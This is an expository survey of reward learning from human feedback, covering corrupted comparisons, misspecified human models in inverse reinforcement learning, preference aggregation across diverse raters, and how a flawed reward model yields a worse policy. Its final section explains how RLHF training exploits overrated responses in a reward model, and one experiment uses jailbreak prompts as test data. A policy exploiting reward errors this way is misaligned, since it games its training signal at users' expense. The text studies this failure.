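Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, work with comparisons. In each round the learner sees a context and picks two actions, and a rater compares them. An adversary sees the pair and the rater's answer, and may flip the answer before the learner receives it. If the adversary flips at most C answers in T rounds, then with high probability, up to logarithmic factors,

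Regret(T) = O( d√T/κ + dC/κ )

where κ is the smallest slope of the choice curve (Feng and Fu use the same letter for its reciprocal). The algorithm fits rewards by maximum likelihood, but gives less weight to comparisons in directions it has rarely tested, where one false answer would distort the estimate most. Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

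The learner must set a tolerance for false answers in advance. Over T rounds, a tolerance of √T does not change the growth rate of regret, so the learner can allow for 1,000 false answers in a million rounds. If the adversary exceeds the tolerance, regret is guaranteed only to grow no faster than T, which is always true. For Bradley-Terry raters, a second algorithm removes the factor 1/κ from the √T term of the regret bound but not from the term for false answers. This factor is about 57 if rewards lie between −2 and 2.

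This result does not cover a bias present in every answer. Suppose raters pick the better response 65% of the time when the learner's model predicts 73%. An adversary could imitate them by flipping about 8% of all answers, or 80,000 in a million rounds. C and the bound then grow in proportion to T. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the choice curve and that the true reward is linear in the features, so its protection against false answers does not extend to errors in the model.

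If the number of false answers is fixed, each one matters less over time because the number of honest answers keeps growing. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, C corrupted rounds out of T correspond to an average error ε of at most √(C/T), which goes to zero as T grows if C stays fixed. With a constant bias, ε does not shrink, and reweighting the comparisons doesn't remove the bias because every answer is biased.

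## How small an error in the model of the human can spoil the inferred reward?

The harm from a constant bias depends on how far it moves the inferred reward. The sharpest theorems on this come from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from a person's actions instead of from comparisons. One theorem bounds the error in the inferred reward by the error in the model of the human, while others show that an arbitrarily small modelling error can ruin the inferred reward. These results are compatible because they allow different sets of reward functions.

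### Learning from behaviour

In IRL, the learner watches a person act in an environment made up of states and actions. It needs a behavioural model, which is a feedback model that turns each reward function into a policy. The most common is the Boltzmann model:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp( b · Q(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the largest total reward obtainable after taking action a in state s, with a reward t steps later multiplied by γ^t. With two actions, the model of the human's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula with Q in place of the reward. The learner has to guess the sharpness b, the discount factor γ, and the transition dynamics, meaning the probability that each action leads to each next state.

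People depart systematically from this model. For example, they underestimate inertia, overestimate their control over random events and give too much weight to immediate rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much the resulting errors in the human model affect the inferred reward. They describe the reward function by parameters θ and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred θ. They measure the error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one.

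### A tiny error with a large effect

Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any dataset, any assumed model and any ε > 0, there is a possible demonstrator whose policy is within a KL divergence of ε from the model in every state and for every reward function. Every action in the dataset is this demonstrator's most likely one, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two parameter lists.

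The proof builds the demonstrator around the data:

1. The learner fits its model to the dataset and infers some parameters θ̃.
2. Choose true parameters θ* far from θ̃.
3. Let the demonstrator act as the model predicts for all parameters except θ*. For θ*, raise the probability density to a very high value in a tiny interval around each observed action.
4. The parameters θ* now explain the data best, but the learner doesn't know about these spikes and still infers θ̃.
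5. Make the intervals narrow enough to bring the KL divergence below ε.

The second step does not always work with a factor of one half. For example, if θ is a single number between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.25. The argument supports only a factor of one quarter, which is still a very large error.

For example, suppose actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and a higher θ favours higher actions. The learner's dataset is a single action, 0.99, from which it infers that θ is close to 1. The demonstrator's θ is actually close to 0, but a quirk multiplies the density in a narrow interval around 0.99 by a billion. If the interval is narrow enough to keep the KL divergence at 0.01, the demonstrator acts inside it only about once in 2,000 tries, even though the observed action has the highest density. Hong and colleagues accept that the construction is adversarial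 and unlikely to arise in practice.

### When small errors stay small

Their second theorem assumes strong log-concavity. This means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c > 0 in every direction. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)

where the KL divergence is taken at the true parameters and averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits.

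The published proof drops a term as if it were a KL divergence, although the term can have either sign. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound:

1. No model predicts the data better than the truth does. The learner's fit at θ̃ can therefore beat its fit at θ* by at most the KL divergence at θ*.
2. By log-concavity, moving a distance D away from the best fit lowers the average log-likelihood by at least (c/2) · D².
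3. So (c/2) · D² is at most the KL divergence, which rearranges to the bound.

This version only needs the learner's own model to be log-concave, and only on average across states. It also covers Bradley-Terry comparisons. In the earlier example, the raters' sharpness is 0.5 but the learner assumes 1. If the true reward gap is 1, the KL divergence is 0.028, and c is 0.197 if gaps lie between −1 and 1. The bound then limits the error in the gap to 0.53, and the actual error is 0.5.

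The bound is on the squared error, so the KL divergence has to fall by a factor of 100 to guarantee a tenfold smaller error. The constant 2/c also increases quickly as rewards grow, and is about 300 instead of 10 if gaps can reach 5.

Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, they bound the KL divergence by

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ*| / ( (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) )

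A similar bound holds for errors about the dynamics. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the error, but their constants are very large. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on the KL divergence is 500, which is too large to be useful.

Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. It implies that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it cannot become attractive again at higher values of θ. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3-by-3 grid, where moving up is best for θ below 4 and above 6 but not in between.

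### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues then simulated demonstrators with realistic biases. In three 8-by-4 grids, a distant goal had a reward of 3 and a nearer waypoint a reward of 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. The learner assumed neither bias and inferred the goal's reward from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. In all three grids, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence.

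They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner inferred the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 actions by simulated demonstrators, who either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

For human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing a version with simplified controls and trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The learner's model mixed this human policy with a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy increased, the KL divergence and the reward error fell.

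These results are encouraging but limited. The learner infers only one number in every experiment, so it can be wrong in few ways. In the human experiment, the mixture also becomes exactly right at one end, so the error had to fall eventually. That experiment is still useful because it shows that the error did not jump at small divergences.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring reward error by Euclidean distance. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it a long way but doesn't change how it ranks policies. Two tiny reward functions with opposite signs rank policies in opposite orders, even though they are very close. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward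 function, which real problems rarely have.

Two kinds of change to a reward function, besides rescaling, never affect how it ranks policies:

- Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state.
- Redistribution raises the reward for one possible result of an action and lowers it for another, keeping the action's expected reward the same.

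Skalse and Abate use a measure called the STARC distance, which removes these differences before comparing two reward functions:

1. For each reward function, find the version with the smallest Euclidean length that potential shaping and redistribution can produce.
2. Rescale it to length 1, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It also bounds the worst-case regret from optimising one reward function instead of the other, as a share of the range of achievable rewards.

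For a single choice between three responses, the first step just subtracts the average reward. Suppose the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0:

| Learned rewards | STARC distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.71 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

Skalse and Abate describe reward functions at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated. By their formula, however, orthogonal reward functions are 0.71 apart, as in the third row. A distance of 0.5 is a smaller error, but it can still lead to choosing the wrong response.

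### What it means for a model to be robust

Let f be the learner's behavioural model and g the person's real one, so that f(R) and g(R) are the policies they produce for a reward function R. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g under four conditions:

- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. The reward function that the learner infers is therefore always close to the true one.
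- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, so the learner would also do well if its model were right.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
- f and g are different.

This definition assumes unlimited data. Its condition must hold for every reward function under consideration, so a single exception violates it. For the Boltzmann model, the condition provably holds exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for some reward function within ε of the true one. A bias is therefore tolerable if it affects behavior in the same way as a small change in what the person wants.

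They then prove that, for any ε below 1, no continuous behavioural model is robust to every change in the policy up to a given size, however small that size is. A model is continuous if a small change to the reward function produces only a small change in the policy. The Boltzmann model is an example.

An example with two responses shows why. Bradley-Terry raters choose y₁ 50.25% of the time if its reward is 0.01 higher than y₂'s, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower. A bias of half a percentage point is therefore enough to make the choice rates in one case match those in the other, even though the STARC distance between the two reward functions is 1.

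The bias could reverse a preference that matters a lot. A rater with such a small reward gap hardly cares which response wins, but a rater with a reward gap of 1 and a sharpness of 0.01 produces exactly the same data.

### Which parameters have to be right?

Getting the choice sharpness b wrong is harmless by this standard. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that a Boltzmann learner with the wrong b still recovers the correct ranking of policies, because the mistake only rescales the reward. (The scale matters later in RLHF, where it interacts with the KL penalty.) The paper also proves that the learner recovers the correct optimal policies from any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The sharpness can therefore vary from state to state without changing which policies are optimal, although it may change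 how the others rank. This second result requires a class of reward functions large enough to fit any such demonstrator's policy.

Errors in the discount factor or the transition dynamics are much more dangerous. A 2024 theorem shows that if the assumed and true discount factors differ at all, a behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged, such as the Boltzmann model, is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, provided that actions affect the next state in at least one state. A parallel theorem covers errors in the dynamics, for models in which redistribution leaves the policy unchanged.

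An example adapted from Skalse and Abate shows the problem with discounting. A person can reach a destination directly, for a reward of 1, or take a two-step detour, with a reward of 0 for the first step and 2 for the second. The person's discount factor is 0.9, so the detour is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With b = 1, the person takes the detour with probability σ(1.8 − 1), or 69%.

The learner sees this 69% but assumes a discount factor of 0.95. If it fixes the direct route's reward at 1, it can only conclude that

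(first reward) + 0.95 · (second reward) = 1.8

Many pairs of rewards satisfy this equation:

| Reward function | First step | Second step | Detour's value at 0.95 | Detour's value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Candidate A | 0 | 1.89 | 1.8 | 1.71 |
| Candidate B | −20 | 22.95 | 1.8 | 0.65 |

Candidates A and B fit the behaviour equally well, but at the person's real discount factor, candidate B makes the detour worse than the direct route. A system that optimised candidate B would usually choose the route the person likes less.

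An error about the dynamics can cause a similar problem. Suppose the learner infers that an action is worth 1 on average and believes it succeeds 80% of the time. Rewards of −10 for success and 45 for failure would fit, since 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 45 = 1. But if the action really succeeds 90% of the time, those rewards make it worth −4.5 on average.

Making rewards depend only on the state and action, not the result, would rule out this simple redistribution. But potential shaping can still produce errors that depend on the dynamics, because an action's effect on the potential depends on where the action leads.

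### Are the worst cases realistic?

Candidate B looks absurd, and a sensible learner might never choose it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concede that a similar objection applies to their theorem about small changes in the policy, because its proof relies on reward functions close to zero, which reasonable assumptions could exclude. They argue that their theorems about discounting and dynamics are different, because for every true reward function there is a very different one that the learner cannot tell apart from it.

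That argument is weaker if extreme rewards are unlikely. In the detour example, reversing the person's preference requires a first reward below −13.4 and a second above 16, while no true reward exceeds 2. A smaller discounting error requires even more extreme rewards. If the learner assumes 0.91 instead of 0.95, the thresholds become −71 and 80.

For the Boltzmann model, the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards goes to zero as the error in the discount factor or the dynamics does, if all true and learned rewards lie within fixed limits and the person's preferences are strong enough to show in their behaviour. This follows from the model's continuity, but it does not show how small the error has to be for a given distance.

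Large costs followed by slightly larger benefits can also be realistic, as when someone pays for a degree or renovates a house. Small discounting errors also have large effects over long periods. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37 with a discount factor of 0.99, but 0.13 with a factor of 0.98.

The two sets of theorems are consistent because no class of reward functions can satisfy the assumptions of both. If the class allows potential shaping, the reward function can change in some directions without changing the policy. The log-likelihood is flat in those directions, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound becomes infinite. If c is positive, the class contains no such directions, so the ambiguity in the detour example cannot arise.

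The risk therefore depends mostly on how flexible the reward function is. Inferring the position of a landing pad is probably safe, while inferring a separate reward for every transition is not. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the class of reward functions but note that it must still contain the true one, and a developer who narrows the class to avoid hidden directions may exclude it. Learning the human model and the reward function together adds ambiguity.

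### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a taste for flashy packaging or high prices.

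This error can make the robot confident without any evidence. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the flashy pack is equally likely to be better by 1 or worse by 1. As in the earlier two-candidate example, three purchases make it 95% sure that the flashy pack is better. But if the shopper never noticed the alternative, those purchases are no evidence of which pack they prefer.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from their own set of options, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set. The researchers measured regret against a robot that knew the correct set, so a negative number means that the mistake helped:

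| Did the person have the best option? | Robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

There were only 24 runs of each type, and the median regret was zero in all five types. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad runs, the worst with a regret of 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, the person had to choose between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative the robot considered was shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person liked both lava and long paths.

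The first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the two sets turns one type of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. They suggest that learners should err towards assuming too many options, though random sets on small grids are weak evidence for this. In a separate test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That extra path led to a regret of 0.67.

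### What carries over to comparisons?

Discounting and transition dynamics don't matter when a rater compares two single responses to a prompt, so the most alarming theorems, which depend on them, do not apply to ordinary chatbot comparisons. The rater's choices still determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, but that constant does not affect how the responses rank.

The construction with narrow spikes does not work for pairwise comparisons either, because a rater has only two options. A KL divergence of 0.01 on a pair limits the error in the choice probability to about 7 percentage points, which can reverse only a close comparison.

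The stability bound carries over if the reward is linear in known features, with c depending on the slope of the logistic curve and on how well the comparisons cover each direction of feature space. If raters almost never compare responses that differ in accuracy, c is tiny, and a slight bias in their choices can badly distort the weight on accuracy. The bound by Zhu and colleagues has the same coverage problem, but here more data of the same kind does not help.

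Freedman and colleagues point out that a comparison also makes the choice set explicit, since the rater chooses between two known options. A written demonstration doesn't show which other answers the writer could have produced. A mediocre answer may be the best the writer could do in the time available, but a learner that assumes the writer considered every possible answer would infer that they preferred it to better ones.

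Comparisons of long agent trajectories are more vulnerable to errors in the model of the human. In the detour example, a rater who compares the two routes by discounted reward gives the learner the same information as a person who walks them. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, candidate B fits the comparisons too.

The problem should also arise if raters judge trajectories by regret, as experiments by Knox and colleagues suggest they tend to. Potential shaping leaves each action's regret unchanged, which is the property the discounting theorem depends on. Regret also depends on what each action was likely to lead to, so inferring the reward requires knowing what the rater believed about the environment. A rater who thinks a command is risky and a learner that assumes it is safe will interpret the same comparison differently.

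## What is lost when many people are modelled as one?

A learner can have the right model of every individual and still fit the wrong model to a group. Suppose 60% of people assign response A a utility (their own reward, on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.6 and response B a utility of 0.5, while the other 40% assign 0 to A and 1 to B. The average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. Everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the same choice sharpness b.

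RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward function to them. When b, the raters' consistency, is 5, the majority picks A 62% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins 38% of all comparisons and the reward function ranks B first. When b is 50, the majority picks A 99% of the time, so A wins 60% of all comparisons and is ranked first. Everyone's utilities are the same in both cases, so the increase in consistency is enough to rank the worse response first.

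Bradley-Terry can always fit the pooled win rate between two responses exactly, because some reward gap matches it, but the fit can fail with three. Suppose everyone values C at 0.55 and b = 5. B then beats C 62.5% of the time, and C beats A 63.9% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, B should therefore beat A 75% of the time, but the actual pooled rate is 62.4%. The pooled choices even violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires a rate of at least 63.9%, although every individual's choices satisfy it.

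### Why noisy choices reveal how much people care

For small utility gaps, the logistic curve is almost straight, and a person picks A with probability of about 1/2 + b · gap/4. Averaging over people gives 1/2 + b · (average gap)/4, so the pooled win rate measures the average utility gap. For large gaps, the curve flattens because a probability can't exceed 1. When b is very high, people almost always pick the option they prefer, so the pooled win rate is close to the share of people who prefer A, regardless of how strongly each person prefers one option.

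In the example, B's true average advantage is 0.34. Dividing the fitted reward gap by b gives the advantage that the learner infers:

| Choice sharpness b | Comparisons won by A | B's inferred advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 38% | 0.10 |
| 20 | 53% | −0.006 |
| 50 | 60% | −0.008 |

The ranking flips at b ≈ 16. However, noisier choices (lower b) require more data. Putting A's win rate two standard errors below 50% takes about 14,000 comparisons at b = 0.1 and about 65 at b = 5.

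### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and slightly annoyed by information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to poorer students. The reward model learns to rank it low, because a Bradley-Terry model fit to evenly sampled pairs ranks responses in order of their Borda scores.

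They also proved that if choices are noiseless, no deterministic algorithm can always rank responses by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. To see why, suppose the minority in the A and B example values B at 0.1 instead of 1. Everyone still ranks the two responses as before, so the noiseless comparisons are the same. But B's average utility is now 0.34, below A's 0.36. A deterministic algorithm has to give the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong about one of them.

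The fit does rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each response. In the example, the deviations are not independent, because the people who like B most are the ones who dislike A.

Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The reward models never saw which standard applied. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

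| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Standard | Both | 25% | 68% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32% | 66% |
| Distributional, lowest 1% of scores | Both | 13% | 66% |

The improvement comes entirely from the cautious scoring rule, since the distributional model did worse than the standard model when it used average scores. Scoring by the lowest 1% penalises responses that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. That makes sense for jailbreaks, but it could also penalise a response that a minority badly needs and the majority dislikes. The experiment tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

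The method can help detect hidden context. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data, 77% for harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. But another version gave 53% for harmlessness data alone, so no fixed threshold separates mixed data from unmixed data.

### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. They assume unlimited comparisons, utilities between 0 and 1, and the same b for everyone. Most of their bounds depend on one quantity:

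D = (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

D is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and b, so it measures how much the curve bends over that range. D is 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.5 at b = 5, and approaches b/2 as b grows.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
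| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D², and at least about b when b is large | Can grow exponentially in b |

At b = 5, the bounds for RLHF without a KL limit are 3.5 and 6.4.

The lower bound for all methods comes from a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. Take b = 5 and a large number of responses. A minority of 2.47% values one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The minority almost always picks the special response, while the majority picks against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.0247, about 2.5 times the 0.0098 of any other, but no algorithm can find it except by luck. (The paper's appendix gives both groups the same share of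 the population, which is a misprint.)

In absolute terms, this loss is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is large because both averages are close to zero. At b = 50, the A and B example has a lower ratio (1.9) but a larger loss (0.34).

The argument requires that each person answers only once. If each person gave several answers, an algorithm might use the correlations between those answers to find the special response. Even then, the lower bound would still apply to any method, including RLHF and Nash learning, that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other response.

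### The exponential loss under a KL limit

The result for RLHF with a KL limit looks alarming, but it depends on an extreme case. Suppose b = 10 and there are three responses:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 99.955% of people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 0.045% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win rate against Z | 0.035% | 0.050% | – |

X has about 220 times the average utility of Y. But nearly all comparisons involve Z, and Y beats Z more often than X does. This is because the majority almost always prefers Z to either, while the minority reliably picks Y over Z. The fitted reward is therefore higher for Y than for X. If the reference policy almost never produces Z, the KL limit prevents RLHF from moving to Z, so it maximizes reward by producing Y rather than X.

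The proof requires Z to be extremely rare under the reference policy, yet to appear in the comparisons thousands of times as often as X or Y. If the reference policy produces Z once in a million responses and the KL limit is log 2, RLHF can shift about 7% of its responses to Z, and the ratio falls from 220 to about 1.3. Developers also often draw the compared responses from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is in that case, and know only the lower bound that applies without a KL limit.

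RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a comparison are not sampled independently. This matters for Chatbot Arena, which fits the same model to votes and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one response to another. It then looks for a policy that no rival within the KL limit beats on average. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the solution without a KL limit is to give each response a third of the time.

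The proof that its distortion is at most D is short:

1. The policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility.
2. Because of how the logistic curve bends, the policy's win rate against that rival is at most 1/2 + b · (its own average utility/4 − the rival's average utility/(4D)).
3. The expression in brackets therefore cannot be negative, so the rival's average utility is at most D times as high.

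This holds for any reference policy and KL limit, and however often each pair appears, as long as every pair appears sometimes. If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, b is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. Nash learning then achieves at least about 43% of the best possible average utility.

Nash learning still makes the basic mistake in the A and B example. At b = 50, A beats B 60% of the time, so Nash learning without a KL limit always chooses A. Its advantage over RLHF is a better worst case.

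The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one version of Nash learning beat RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons on a summarisation task. Nash learning optimises win rate, so this result is not evidence of higher average utility. The method is also harder to run, because training must solve a game between two policies instead of maximising one score.

### What average utility assumes about people

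Averaging utilities assumes that a gain of 0.1 for one person matters as much as a gain of 0.1 for another. We cannot check this from people's choices, because we can infer only the product of b and the utility gap from them. The bounds avoid this problem by assuming that b is the same for everyone, which implies that people who choose more consistently care more.

In the A and B example, suppose the minority values B at 0.1 but chooses with a sharpness of 50, while the majority's sharpness is still 5. The minority then picks B exactly as often as people who value it at 1 with a sharpness of 5. The data are the same, but A now has the higher average utility. More comparisons per person would not reveal the difference, since each individual's choices are also the same. People may choose consistently because they are careful or know the subject well, rather than because they have more at stake.

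A policy can have high average utility and still serve one group badly. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for aligning a system with a diverse population.

### Can comparisons reveal that a population is mixed?

Developers could avoid some of these losses if they could tell how preferences vary. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows with a simple example that one comparison per person is not enough for this. Suppose half of a population likes a feature, such as formality, exactly as much as the other half dislikes it. Every comparison then splits evenly, however strongly people feel.

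Asking each person to choose among three responses can reveal how strongly people disagree. Suppose the responses have formality 1, 0 and −1, and reward is 3 times formality for half of the people and −3 times formality for the other half. With b = 1, people pick the middle response 5% of the time. If the multipliers are 0.3 and −0.3, they pick it 32% of the time. More generally, Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that three-way choices identify the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited people and sufficiently varied responses. The result assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that everyone follows the three-way version of Bradley-Terry.

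Developers can also ask the same person the same question twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that

(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement between one person's two answers) = τ/2

where τ measures lasting differences between people. It is the variance, across people, of the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. In the A and B example with b = 5, two random people disagree 47% of the time, but one person's two answers disagree only 29% of the time. If everyone had the same preferences and A still won 38% of comparisons, both figures would be 47%.

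The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their preferences. If raters remember their first answer and repeat it, ordinary noise looks like lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. They also show that forced choices hide ties and refusals, which developers can measure by letting raters abstain.

### Reward models for individuals and groups

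If developers know who made each comparison, they can fit a separate reward function for each person. Most people provide too few comparisons for this, so personalised models share information between them. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, model person i's reward as

r_i(x, y) = θ_i · ψ(x, y)

where ψ is a list of k features that the learner estimates from everyone's data and θ_i is the weight that person i gives to each feature. With N people and n comparisons each, the error in the shared features shrinks as the total N · n grows. The error in personal weights shrinks only with n, and its squared size is roughly proportional to (k + log N)/n. If 100,000 people each make five comparisons, the learner has 500,000 comparisons for the features but only five for each person's weights. The theorem also assumes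 that the true rewards have this form and that the learner knows the choice curve.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses the same idea and proves an error bound that depends on the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons, so collecting more answers from the same few people does not replace recruiting new ones. In its experiments with language models, personalisation helped more when there were more raters and they disagreed more. The model could also adapt to people whose preferences were absent from the training data.

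A less demanding approach is to personalise by group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee for Nash learning to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. Each person makes one comparison, and the learner knows which groups they belong to. For m responses, K groups and T people, a share p of whom belong to a given group, the largest margin by which any fixed policy can beat the learned one within that group is about

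√( (m − 1) · log K / (T · p) )

up to constants and smaller terms. As this margin shrinks, the group's distortion falls to at most D. If the members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows the policy to give every time, it falls to 1.

Adding groups only slightly increases the data needed, because the number of groups, K, appears only inside a logarithm, but covering small groups requires many more people in total. The constants are also large. With four responses, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 for a group takes about 190,000 comparisons from that group's members.

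In practice the method worked with far less data. Brodkey and colleagues took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one noiseless comparison per person. For the worst-served of six groups, the ratio of the best achievable average rating to the actual one was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which trains on the pooled population. Choosing coffees at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning was worse for the worst-served group than random choice. The researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, so other groups might benefit less.

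## How does a wrong reward model turn into a worse policy?

A wrong reward function does harm only when a policy acts on it. The second stage of RLHF searches for responses with a high learned reward, so it tends to select responses that the reward model overrates. A reward model can therefore predict raters' choices well and still produce a bad policy.

### Small training error, large regret

Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one. If a policy maximises the average of r̂, its regret is at most

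(average of r − r̂ over the best policy's responses) + (average of r̂ − r over the trained policy's responses)

The first term is how much the reward model underrates the best policy's responses, and the second is how much it overrates the trained policy's responses. Training error measures neither, because it averages over the responses in the comparison data.

For example, suppose the best response has a reward of 1, and the reward model is exactly right about every response but one. That response has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1.1, but it makes up only one in 10,000 responses in the data, so the average error is 0.00011. A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the overrated response, so it gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

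A small enough training error guarantees small regret, but how small the error must be depends on how well the data covers the possible responses. If every response makes up at least a share p of the data and the average absolute error is ε, no single error can exceed ε/p, so regret is at most 2ε/p. If p is one in a million, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 this way requires ε below 0.00000005. A language model can produce so many different responses that p is practically zero, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

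The logistic curve also makes large errors hard to detect. If the true gap between two responses is 5, raters pick the better one 99.3% of the time, and a model that puts the gap at 8 predicts 99.97%. The mistake adds only 0.014 to the average loss per comparison. But at λ = 1 it multiplies the trained policy's odds of giving the better response rather than the other by e³, or about 20.

Pessimistic methods, such as the one from Zhu and colleagues, address the coverage problem by lowering the estimated rewards of rarely compared responses. Ordinary RLHF uses a KL penalty instead.

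### What the KL penalty limits

If true and learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty stops the policy from giving any response more than exp(1/λ) times as often as the reference policy does. Suppose the average absolute error is ε over the reference policy's responses. Applying the same argument to the penalised objective, regret relative to the best penalised policy is at most

2 · exp(1/λ) · ε

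That is about 5ε at λ = 1 and 44,000ε at λ = 0.1. A smaller λ lets the policy improve more but also exploit rarer mistakes.

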